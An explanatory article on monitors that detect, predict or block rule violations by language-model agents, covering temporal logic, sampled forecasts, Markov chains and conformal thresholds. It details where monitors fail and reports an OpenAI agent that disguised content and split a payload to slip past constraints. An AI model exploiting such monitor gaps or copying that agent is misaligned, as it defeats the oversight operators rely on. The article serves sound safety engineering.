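# Monitors that intervene: changing an AI system's inputs or outputs to prevent predicted violations

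## What does a monitor do, and what changes when it is allowed to act?

A monitor is a program that runs alongside another system, reads what that system receives and produces, and checks whether it follows a stated rule. Computer scientists call the study of such programs runtime verification, a field that grew out of a workshop founded in 2001. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, contrast it with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and, for large systems, soon reaches more states than a computer can check. A monitor examines only the execution taking place, so it covers less but can give precise information about that run.

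That trade-off suits products built on large language models. A company that connects a model to its tools, so that the model can act as an "agent", often has no access to the model's internals and can only observe its inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats monitoring AI systems for risky behaviour and intervening before it causes harm as a key safeguard, and lists hardware, inputs and outputs among the places developers can monitor.

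Some monitors only report. Others change what the system receives or produces, so that a violation they predict becomes less likely.

### A rule on a history

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe an AI system as operating in steps. At step $t$ the system receives an input $i_t$ and produces an output $o_t$, which may depend on everything that came before. The sequence so far, $(i_1, o_1, \dots, i_t, o_t)$, is the history. A property is a function that takes a history and returns a verdict: satisfied, violated, or not yet decided.

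One of their examples is a rule that a shop's customer-service agent must not ship a product until the shop has confirmation of payment. An order that breaks this rule might look like this.

| Step | Input | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer orders a kettle | The agent queries the payment provider | Not yet decided |
| 2 | The provider replies "pending" | The agent tells the customer to expect a delay | Not yet decided |
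| 3 | The customer writes "I've paid, please hurry" | The agent issues the shipping command | Violated |

The verdicts "violated" and "satisfied" are both final. "Violated" means that no continuation of the history could satisfy the rule, so a confirmation that arrives an hour after step 3 doesn't change the verdict. If the confirmation had arrived before the agent shipped, the rule would have been satisfied, and nothing later in that order could have broken it. Some rules never produce a "violated" verdict. Alamdari and colleagues mention the requirement that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. This rule has no deadline, so payment months later still complies and a monitor can never report a violation.

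The rule is about facts, but the history is text, so a component called the labeller has to read the text and determine that "I've paid" is a customer's claim and not a confirmation. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labeller makes no mistakes and leaves out no relevant fact, their monitor never returns a wrong "violated" or a wrong "satisfied". For a rule as precise as the shop's, wrong verdicts about the past therefore come from the labeller. Forecasts can also be wrong because the future is uncertain.

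### Four roles for the same rule

The least demanding role is auditing. At the end of the month, a program works through the shop's logs and returns a verdict after every step. The verdicts show that the kettle order broke the rule at step 3. Any monitor can do this job if the auditor runs it on longer and longer stretches of the log, and it needs only read access to the records. Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*, point out that an offline check can go back and forth through the whole record and hardly slows the system down, but that it finds everything late. They recommend it mainly for double-checking systems that already deserve a fair amount of confidence. By the time the shop's auditor reports the violation, the kettle has been delivered, though the shop can still send a bill and repair the agent.

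A detecting monitor computes the same verdict while the order is in progress, so it needs read access to the live exchange. At step 3 it alerts the staff. If they're quick, they can phone the warehouse before the van leaves. If it has already left, they can ask the courier to turn round. A recall may recover the kettle, but it can't undo the violation.

A predictive monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next $k$ steps, called the horizon, so besides reading what has already happened, it needs a way to work out what the agent is likely to do next. At step 2, when the payment is pending and the customer is impatient, it might estimate the risk at 0.3. Once the product has left the warehouse, the monitor has nothing left to predict about this order, and its estimate is useful only for other orders.

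An intervening monitor must be able to change what reaches the agent or stop the agent's outputs before they take effect. Alamdari and colleagues define it, roughly, as a program that may replace the next input and output as long as the replacement does not make the predicted outcome worse. Once an order's parcel has shipped, for example, the monitor has no command left to withhold and can only detect a violation for that order.

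The shop's rule requires little forecasting at the last moment. A monitor that can see both a proposed shipping command and a "pending" record can compute that executing the command would break the rule. Forecasts are useful when the last moment is too late to intervene, or when the violation consists of doing nothing. Suppose the shop also promises to ship within two days of payment. An agent that forgets an order issues no command to block, so a monitor has to prompt it while there is still time to ship.

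### Changing the input or changing the output

At step 3, the monitor could add a line to the prompt before the agent processes it, saying "Payment for this order is still pending. Do not ship." Or it could leave the input alone, wait for the shipping command, and withhold it or replace it with a harmless message. Withholding prevents that one command from running, whereas an agent that gets a reminder may ship anyway. But a reminder can be added earlier, and an unnecessary one does limited damage because the agent can still ship if it then receives a genuine confirmation.

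Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses monitors that change both its inputs and its outputs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A separate classifier, itself a language model, evaluates actions such as shell commands before they run and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The agent then receives the refusal as a tool result with an instruction to find a safer path, so blocking an output also changes the next input. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the user. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) announced in August that auto mode had become Claude Code's default setting.

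A monitor that can change an agent's inputs or outputs is not much use unless it can also read the information it needs to judge them. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The designers removed the agent's prose because it could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. This seems sensible for a coding agent, and Anthropic reports that adding both back worsened performance on its tests of overeager behaviour. The same design would fail in the shop, where the payment provider's "confirmed" is a tool result. A classifier that never receives tool results could not tell a paid order from an unpaid one, so it would need its own trusted connection to the payment records.

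### In the path of the action or beside it

Ahrendt and colleagues call a monitor's reaction passive if it leaves the system's execution more or less unchanged, and active if it affects it. Whether an active reaction comes in time depends on whether the system waits for the monitor. Cassar and colleagues place monitors on a spectrum according to how much the system waits. At one end, the entire system halts at every event until the monitor has finished its check, so violations are detected immediately but the system runs slowly. At the other end, the system sends a record of each event to the monitor's buffer and continues without waiting. In their example, users must log in before making a transaction. A component breaks this rule, and by the time the monitor finds the violation, the component has already gone on to the late login. Cassar and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that such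 a monitor could effectively mitigate the misbehaviour.

A compromise that suits the shop well is for the system to wait only at events that could break the rule directly. Shipping commands wait, while queries and messages to customers go straight through. Claude Code similarly lets searches, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, and only actions with a real potential for damage wait for it.

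Waiting alone does not prevent a violation, however. In the compromise that Cassar and colleagues describe, the component stops *after* committing the transaction that broke the rule. That is soon enough for detection but too late for the kettle, where the check has to come before the command takes effect. Ahrendt and colleagues describe a common technique, call interception, in which a wrapper around a library function runs the monitor's code before or after the original function. The wrapper can block a shipment if the check runs before the call, but can only report it promptly if the check runs after.

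OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flags suspicious behaviour but does not intervene itself, and OpenAI sends the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia reported that the monitor has access to the full conversation history in standard deployments, and that less than 0.1% of traffic is not covered. In one session, an agent disguised suspicious content and split a payload into innocent-looking steps before switching to an approach that complied with its constraints. OpenAI found that the wording of its developer prompt had encouraged this and revised it. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop. A monitor that only flags can therefore still change an agent's behaviour, but it does so through people and in later sessions.

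### How good is an alarm?

A predictive monitor produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers an alarm. Suppose the shop sets the threshold at 0.5 and tests its monitor silently on 1,000 orders, scoring each one while payment is still pending. The agent later ships 50 of these orders without confirmation. The counts are invented, but the proportions are not unusual for rare failures.

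| | Agent ships unpaid (50) | Agent keeps to the rule (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 38 |
| No alarm | 10 | 912 |

The monitor missed 10 of the 50 violations, or 20%. It also raised alarms on 38 of the 950 good orders, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Even at 4%, almost half of its 78 alarms were false, because good orders far outnumber bad ones.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might reduce the misses to 2 and raise the false alarms to 190. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad order a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often orders go wrong, so about 30% of orders with a score of 0.3 should go wrong. Halving every score from a calibrated monitor would leave the ranking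 and the AUROC unchanged, but the scores would no longer be calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce no alarms. A shop that wants to weigh the risk of an unpaid kettle against the harm of a delay needs calibrated scores, even if the ranking is perfect.

Anthropic's published figures show the tradeoff between misses and false alarms in a working product. Its classifier starts with a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. This filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and let through 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases. A slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, adding the second stage raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%.

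Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and it doesn't account for how typical the curated cases are. The false-alarm rate is per action, not per session. If errors were independent, a session with 200 such actions, all harmless, would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block.

### What an error does

So far the shop's monitor has only reported. Suppose each alarm now puts the order on hold, so that the agent can't ship it until a clerk has looked at it. The monitor still misses 10 violations, so 10 kettles still ship unpaid. The 40 correct alarms now prevent 40 violations, assuming the clerk gets them right. The 38 false alarms used to be only wrong reports, each of which took a clerk a minute while the customer still got the kettle on time. Now they change what happens to the orders, and 38 customers whose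 orders would have gone through properly may have to wait.

The effect of letting a monitor act depends on the intervention. Anthropic designed its refusals so that an agent that is wrongly blocked usually has to retry only once, rather than lose the whole session. Without that design, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious nuisance in long tasks.

Letting the monitor act also makes the shop's table of counts less reliable, because the counts depend on orders that ran to the end undisturbed. Once the monitor puts an order on hold, nobody can observe whether the agent would have waited for the payment anyway. If the monitor holds 40 orders in a month and the shop sees no violations, the monitor could have stopped 40 bad shipments or interrupted 40 orders that were going well. To tell the difference, the shop needs evidence from orders that the monitor scored but did not interrupt.

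## How can a monitor foresee a violation?

To predict whether an order will break the rule, a monitor has to work out what the rule still requires after what has already happened, then estimate what the agent will do next. The first step is logic, which a program can do exactly if someone has written the rule in a formal language. The second is uncertain because the agent is unpredictable. Both depend on the facts the labeller supplies.

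### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Alamdari and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, a language that engineers use to specify how software and hardware should behave over time. Its basic units are facts that are true or false at each step. The shop needs two of them: *paid*, which is true at the step when the provider's confirmation arrives, and *ship*, which is true at the step when the agent issues the shipping command. "Not", "and" and "or" combine facts within a step, and four operators connect steps:

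- Next, $\bigcirc p$: $p$ is true at the next step.
- Always, $\Box p$: $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- Eventually, $\Diamond p$: $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- Until, $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$: $q$ becomes true at some point, and $p$ is true at every step before that.

The shop's rule is then $\neg \mathit{ship}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{paid}$, or "no shipping until payment". Strictly, "until" also requires payment to arrive eventually, so an order that is never paid for and never shipped would violate the rule. Adding "or never ship" would allow for that case, but the monitor's verdict on any finite history would be the same.

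A formula in this logic is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, but a monitor only ever has a finite one. The three-valued verdict accounts for this by becoming final only when every possible continuation would give the formula the same truth value.

No program can try infinitely many continuations one by one, so monitors usually rely on a formula compiled in advance into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*). Alamdari and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after every step. This lets a shop add or drop a rule without recompiling anything, and a person can read the rewritten formula.

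### What the rule still requires

The rewriting splits a rule into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on. For "until", the split is

$$p\ \mathcal{U}\ q \;\equiv\; q \,\lor\, \bigl(p \land \bigcirc (p\ \mathcal{U}\ q)\bigr).$$

Either $q$ holds now and nothing more is required, or $p$ holds now and the whole rule applies again from the next step. The monitor replaces the first $q$ and the first $p$ on the right-hand side with the labeller's truth values for the current step. The remaining formula is the residual rule.

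At steps 1 and 2 of the kettle order, no confirmation has arrived and the agent has not shipped, so the residual rule is the original rule. At step 3 the agent ships without a confirmation. Both halves of the split are now false, so the residual rule is "false" and the verdict is "violated". If the provider had confirmed the payment at step 3, the residual rule would have been "true".

This rule doesn't change on its way to a verdict, so the shop's other promise, to ship within two days of payment, illustrates the method better. With one step per day, it is

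$$\Box\bigl(\mathit{paid} \rightarrow (\mathit{ship} \lor \bigcirc \mathit{ship} \lor \bigcirc\bigcirc \mathit{ship})\bigr).$$

Suppose the confirmation arrives on Monday and the agent forgets the order.

| Day | Facts | Residual rule for this order | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | *paid* | $\mathit{ship} \lor \bigcirc \mathit{ship}$ | Ship on Tuesday or Wednesday |
| Tuesday | none | $\mathit{ship}$ | Ship on Wednesday |
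| Wednesday | none | false | Violated |

Without any estimate of the agent's habits, a monitor can work out on Tuesday night that Wednesday is the last chance, but not how likely the agent is to remember.

Each rewrite preserves truth, meaning that a sequence fulfils the rule from one step on exactly when the rest of the sequence fulfils the residual rule from the next step on. So if the residual rule becomes "false", every continuation of the history violates the original rule, and if it becomes "true", every continuation fulfils it. A monitor with a perfect labeller therefore never returns a wrong final verdict. This soundness theorem covers every formula of the logic and every finite history.

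The theorem doesn't guarantee the earliest possible verdict. Suppose one department requires every order to ship eventually, and another requires that an order under review never ships. No continuation can satisfy both, so the correct verdict on an order under review is "violated" from the first day. But as long as nothing ships, the rewriting produces the same two requirements every day, and the monitor outputs "not yet decided" forever. Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That's plausible for a single rule but less plausible for a set of rules from several departments, which somebody should check for contradictions before the monitor starts.

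### How often is the labeller right?

Alamdari and colleagues used language models as labellers and measured their accuracy in three text-based environments: Trucks, a logistics puzzle from a planning competition; TextWorld, a cooking game; and ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out school-level experiments.

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
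| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In Trucks, the smallest model did about as well as the largest, which suggests that the task or the prompt limits performance. One possible explanation is that the labelling prompt covers one action at a time, while many Trucks rules concern facts that depend on all the earlier loading and unloading, such as whether a loading area is free.

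Even a labeller with 0.98 accuracy can still make a mistake during a run, because a monitor needs many labels. If errors were independent, 30 labels at 0.98 accuracy would all be correct only 55% of the time, and ten labels at 0.78 only 8% of the time. Many errors would be harmless, but if the labeller mistakes "I've paid" for a confirmation just once, the residual rule becomes "true" and the monitor will never report a violation for that order. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that restores the original rule after each final verdict, so that one bad label doesn't end the monitoring.

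### Why not just ask a language model?

A simpler design gives a language model the log and the rules and asks it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their method over 40 runs. Even small labelling models combined with the rewriting beat the largest models working alone as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably help, so their errors seem to come from reasoning about order and timing as well as from reading the log. The comparison somewhat favours the rewriting, because the reference verdicts came from the same program with perfect labels. A judge that interpreted a rule slightly differently would lose points.

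In a second set of tests, without the program, the researchers generated logs of random events, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether a complete log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule was "eventually A, and at some later point B". The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, arranged as a tree.

They first varied the gap between the relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models' accuracy began to drop at a gap of about 10 and fell nearly to chance, while frontier models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the frontier models declined too. The pattern was similar when they raised the number of rules from 1 to 20 or described more objects at each step. Neither more precise English nor adding the formula itself reliably improved accuracy.

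Some of the decline may come from the amount of text rather than the size of the gap, because the logs grew longer as the gap grew. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Newer models probably stay accurate over larger gaps, and a model that can write and run a short script could find an A followed by a B across any gap. The script would then be doing the checking, which is roughly what Alamdari and colleagues recommend.

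These tests all involved judging a finished log. One could also ask a model directly how likely a future violation is, an option Alamdari and colleagues mention. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests that skill with 1,000 sequences of actions from five areas, including cybersecurity and politics. The model receives only the steps before the first openly unethical action and has to estimate whether the sequence will end in one.

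### Sampling possible futures

Alamdari and colleagues define a predictive monitor as a program that takes a history $h$ and returns the probability that the verdicts at the current step and the next $k$ steps will form a given pattern. For a shop that wants to avoid violations, the pattern is any sequence of verdicts that contains "violated", and the probability is the predicted risk:

$$r_k(h) = \Pr\bigl[\text{the rule is violated now or within the next } k \text{ steps} \mid h\bigr].$$

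The definition leaves open how to compute this number. Their method is to let the agent's own model play the order forward. The monitor copies the history, has the model generate the next $k$ outputs, labels each one, rewrites the rule after each step, and records whether the residual rule becomes "false". It does this $m$ times and takes the share of continuations that broke the rule:

$$\hat r_k(h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} V_j, \qquad V_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if continuation } j \text{ breaks the rule} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

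The shipping commands in these copies go nowhere, so no kettle leaves the warehouse.

Suppose the true risk after step 2 is 0.3 and the monitor draws ten continuations. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.14,$$

so estimates anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 would be unremarkable. If the monitor raises an alarm at an estimate of 0.5 or more, it will do so for such an order about 15% of the time. If it repeats the estimate at ten steps while the true risk stays at 0.3, it will raise at least one alarm with a probability of about 80%. Ten continuations are also too few for rare failures. With a true risk of 0.05, the monitor returns an estimate of exactly zero 60% of the time.

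The standard error falls slowly as the number of continuations grows. It is 0.07 with 40 continuations, and getting it down to 0.01 would take 2,100. Alamdari and colleagues don't report how many continuations they drew, so it's hard to say how noisy their estimates were.

The estimates are also biased in a way that more continuations would not fix. The researchers ran their agents at a temperature of 0.2 but sampled the continuations at 0.8, and a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. More random continuations reveal more ways an order could go wrong, which may be useful for a warning system, but the share that fails reflects the failure rate of a more erratic agent than the one handling the order. A shop that needs calibrated probabilities would have to sample at the agent's own temperature or correct the estimates against real outcomes.

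### How far ahead, and at what cost?

Each estimate takes $m \times k$ calls to the agent's model, plus whatever the labeller needs. With $m = 10$ and $k = 3$, that is 30 extra calls at every step, so the monitor would make 600 calls for an order that takes the agent 20. The shop has to pay for all of them, but the ten copies can run in parallel, so the delay at each step is closer to three calls than to thirty. The monitor can also use the same continuations to check every rule.

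Alamdari and colleagues used a horizon of three steps when they let predictions trigger interventions. If the horizon is too short, the monitor can't foresee some violations. On Monday, just after the payment, a monitor with $k = 1$ estimates the risk of breaking the two-day promise as zero, because the deadline is two steps away. A longer horizon leaves more time to act but also raises the estimates. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking a rule at each step has a 14% risk over three steps and a 40% risk over ten, so a shop that changes the horizon has to choose its threshold again.

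The simulated orders also need inputs, since what the agent does depends on what customers and tools send it. Alamdari and colleagues simplify by leaving the later inputs empty, which in the shop's case removes the events that matter most. The payment provider can't send a confirmation in a simulated future, so if the agent ships there, the monitor counts a violation, even though in reality the confirmation might have come first. This raises the estimate. Customers can't write "please hurry" either, which lowers the estimate, since that message came right before the violation in the kettle order. The shop can't tell in advance which effect will be larger. The simplification probably distorts the estimate less in a puzzle like Trucks, where most facts follow from the agent's own moves.

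One remedy is to simulate the inputs as well, using a model of the environment called a world model. Results so far are mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more heavily on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, the predictions could make agents complete fewer tasks, and the method required substantially more computation. *DreamGuard* (2026) also raises concerns about the computation required when a language model has to reason through the consequences of every action, and proposes a more efficient world model.

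### Learning a Markov chain from past runs

A monitor can also reduce model calls by doing most of its work in advance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, records runs of an agent before deployment, builds a small statistical model from them, and looks up the risk in that model while the agent works.

To use ProbGuard, an expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, and each combination of answers becomes a state. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. ProbGuard then counts how often the robot moved from one state to another. For example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a table of states and the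 probabilities of moving between them. A standard program can use this table to calculate how likely a run is to reach an unsafe state.

The shop could do the same. Suppose its records contain 100 steps that began with a payment pending. In 60 of them the payment stayed pending, in 30 it arrived, and in 10 the agent shipped unpaid. The probability $x$ that a pending order eventually breaks the rule then satisfies

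$$x = 0.1 + 0.6x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 0.25.$$

The risk within the next three steps is $0.1 + 0.06 + 0.036 \approx 0.2$. Neither result requires calling the agent's model. To handle deadlines, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state, which serves the same purpose as the residual rule did between Monday and Wednesday.

For the household agent, calculating a risk from scratch took 430 milliseconds on average. When ProbGuard calculated the risks for all states in advance, looking one up took less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states. But each additional fact can double the number of states, so calculating in advance only works if a few facts are enough to predict a violation.

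The method relies on a Markov chain, which assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. The kettle order and an order from a customer who is happy to wait are both "pending", so both get a risk of 0.25. The shop could add a fact to the state to mark impatient customers, but it would then have to split the same 100 records among more states.

Wang and colleagues also guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability lies within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with a confidence of at least $1 - \delta$. For a margin of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, they say this requires 185 to 1,016 runs for their driving scenarios, and between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger form of the guarantee in household tasks. They used 30 runs per scenario in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover the monitors they tested, as they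 acknowledge. It also doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts, however many runs are recorded.

The experiments therefore have to be judged on their own. ProbGuard was tested in a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. It raised an alarm when the predicted safety fell below a threshold, and it did so before the violation in all seven scenarios that contained one. Wang and colleagues also ran it on trips without violations.

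| Alarm if predicted safety is below | Warning time, shortest to longest | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the threshold that gave the 38.66-second warning, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe trip. The long warning is therefore not impressive in itself, since a monitor that always raises an alarm gives the earliest warnings. The row for 0.3 is more useful, and its results are more modest. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. The shortest, at 0.01 seconds, left less time than the tenth of a second that ProbGuard needs for its own calculation.

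*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies similar mathematics to language-model agents that use tools. Its states record what data the agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. These facts accumulate over a run, so the current state includes some of the history that a Markov chain would otherwise lose.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

ProbGuard's false-alarm rate went from 0 to 75% between two plausible thresholds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of choosing a threshold. Its method accepts any score that carries some information about safety, and chooses the threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a limit the user sets.

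Their system, CRC Monitor, receives a safety score after every step, for example from a second model that estimates whether a half-finished solution to a maths problem is on the right track. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To set $\lambda$, the shop would need $n$ recorded orders that turned out well. For each candidate threshold, it counts the number $F(\lambda)$ of these orders on which the monitor would have raised an alarm at any step. It then picks the highest threshold for which

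$$\frac{F(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest false-alarm rate the shop will accept. The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The added ones treat the next good order as if it were certain to cause a false alarm, which makes up for the luck involved in a limited sample. With 100 good orders and a limit of 5%, at most four of them may trigger an alarm. With fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies.

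An order counts as one false alarm no matter how often its score dips, so the limit applies to the whole order. The limit therefore accounts for the repeated checks that gave the sampling monitor an 80% chance of an alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit missed violations instead of false alarms. The shop's test, in which the monitor missed 10 of 50 violations, would not guarantee a miss rate of at most 20%, because $11/51$ is 21.6%. The shop would have to find a threshold with nine misses and accept more false alarms.

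The guarantee assumes that the recorded orders and the future ones come from the same distribution. A new version of the agent, a Christmas rush or a customer who has learned to fool the scoring model would break that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average over the recordings the shop might have collected, so a shop with an unlucky set can exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues provide a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

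They compared CRC Monitor with e-valuator, a more complex system that uses the whole sequence of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%.

| Test | Bad outputs caught (CRC Monitor / e-valuator) | Share of the output complete at the alarm (CRC Monitor / e-valuator) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% / 80% | 35% / 40% |
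| Maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% / 76% | 40% / 49% |
| FineHarm, harmful text | 99.5% / 99.5% | 14% / 14% |
| Red Teaming, conversations with attackers | 32% / 54% | 26% / 55% |

In the first three tests, this is a strong result for such a simple rule. In the fourth, CRC Monitor raised its alarms much earlier but missed two thirds of the harmful conversations. The averages in the last column include only the outputs each monitor caught, so CRC Monitor may look fast only because it caught mostly conversations that turned harmful early.

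The quality of the score matters more than the method for setting the threshold. The scoring model for FineHarm had been trained on that kind of data, while Schirmer and colleagues used a general-purpose safety classifier for the Red Teaming conversations. For the maths problems, they also tried using the model's own confidence in its words as the score, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% for the dedicated scoring model.

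Calibration can't make up for a poor score. A monitor that raises an alarm on a random 5% of orders keeps its false-alarm rate at 5%, but it catches only 5% of the violations. A limit on false alarms is useful to a shop only if it comes with a measured detection rate. Even a 20% limit that actually held would be hard to accept, since it would allow the monitor to stop 190 of the shop's 950 good orders.

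The limit also applies only to the unit the shop calibrated on. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists this "deployment unit" among the things to audit before accepting a claim about a monitor. If the shop calibrates to a 5% false alarm rate on single orders and then runs the monitor on sessions of 20 orders, a session in which everything goes well has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

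Calibration can be combined with either of the other methods. A shop could use the safety predicted from sampled continuations or a Markov chain as the score, and set the threshold as Schirmer and colleagues do. It would then matter little that the continuations came from a more erratic agent, as long as risky orders still tended to score worse than safe ones. The limit applies to a monitor that stops the run at the first alarm, because until then nothing has interfered with the order and it still resembles the recordings. If the monitor changes an input and lets the agent carry on, later scores come from a kind of order that the recordings don't contain, and the limit no longer applies to them.

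## What must a change to an input or output achieve?

A monitor that changes an input and lets the agent continue needs a test to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Alamdari and colleagues include one in their definition of an intervening monitor. It is an inequality that compares the prediction for the order with the change to the prediction for the order without it.

### The published inequality

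Call the history so far $h$, the next input $i$, and the output the agent proposes $o$. The monitor turns these into $i'$ and $o'$, either of which may be the same as before. Alamdari and colleagues require that

$$\hat f_\pi^k(h \circ \langle i', o' \rangle) \;\geq\; \hat f_\pi^k(h \circ \langle i, o \rangle).$$

- $h \circ \langle i, o \rangle$ is the history with the new input and output added.
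- $f$ is the property, which turns a history into a verdict.
- $\pi$ is the pattern, a set of verdict sequences, such as all sequences that don't contain "violated".
- $k$ is the horizon.
- $\hat f_\pi^k$ is the predicted probability that the verdicts at the step just added and the next $k$ steps form a sequence in $\pi$.

When the pattern is "no violation", $\hat f_\pi^k$ is the predicted safety. At step 3 of the kettle order, the input is "I've paid, please hurry" and the proposed output is the shipping command. Adding that pair to the history immediately breaks the rule, so the predicted safety is 0. Suppose the monitor replaces the command with a message saying that the kettle will ship once the provider confirms the payment. If two of ten sampled continuations still end in an unpaid shipment, the predicted safety is 0.8, and the change meets the requirement.

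If the pattern is undesirable, such as a violation, $\hat f_\pi^k$ is the predicted risk. A good change lowers this risk, so the $\geq$ becomes $\leq$. This is equivalent to the requirement for safety, because risk is one minus safety.

It's easy to compare the estimate with the threshold in the wrong direction, because the paper does it both ways. Its description of resampling rejects an output if the estimate is below a threshold, which is right for a desirable pattern, while its algorithm intervenes if the estimate is at or above a threshold, which is right for an undesirable one. A developer who combined the pattern from one with the comparison from the other would build a monitor that rejects the safest outputs. Wang and colleagues avoid this by always tracking the probability of staying safe.

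### A monitor that does nothing passes

Because the inequality only requires "no lower", a monitor that never changes anything satisfies it at every step. The abstract of *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, the 2025 workshop version by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, presents intervening monitors as a way to pre-empt predicted violations, but the definition doesn't require them to pre-empt any.

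No monitor could meet a strict inequality at every step, though. If the predicted safety is already 1, no change can raise it, and if the agent has shipped the kettle unpaid, no change can raise it above 0. A better version requires a strict increase only when the monitor changes something. This rules out pointless changes, at least if the predictions are exact, but it still accepts an improvement from 0.700 to 0.701.

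Another option is to require the change to reach a fixed level of safety. The resampling method of Alamdari and colleagues does this by rejecting any output below a safety threshold and drawing new ones until one reaches it. ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, intervenes when the predicted safety drops below a level $\theta$, but $\theta$ does not determine what the intervention has to achieve.

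Such an output may not always exist. If a customer is furious, perhaps no reply would bring the predicted safety up to 0.9, and the method as described would keep drawing replies forever. If the shop caps the number of draws and falls back on the original output, it discards a reply that would have raised the predicted safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

The monitor could also require an increase larger than the error in its estimates. Calculating how often each requirement lets through a change that has no effect would help show what this one gains.

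### Estimation error

Suppose the agent's proposed output has a true risk of 0.3, and the monitor considers a substitute whose true risk is also 0.3. It samples ten continuations for each. The two estimates are equally likely to come out in either order, and they tie about 19% of the time. The useless substitute therefore has a predicted risk no higher than the original's in

$$\frac{1 - 0.19}{2} + 0.19 \approx 60\%$$

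of cases. Requiring a strictly lower risk brings this down to 40%.

The table gives the same calculation for other substitutes and requirements. In every case, the original's true risk is 0.3 and the monitor draws ten continuations per option.

| To pass, the substitute's predicted risk must be | True risk 0.4 | True risk 0.3 | Best of five, all with true risk 0.3 | True risk 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
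| no higher than the original's | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| lower than the original's | 24% | 40% | 74% | 97% |
| at most 0.1 | 5% | 15% | 55% | 100% |
| at least 0.4 below the original's | 2% | 4% | 13% | 35% |

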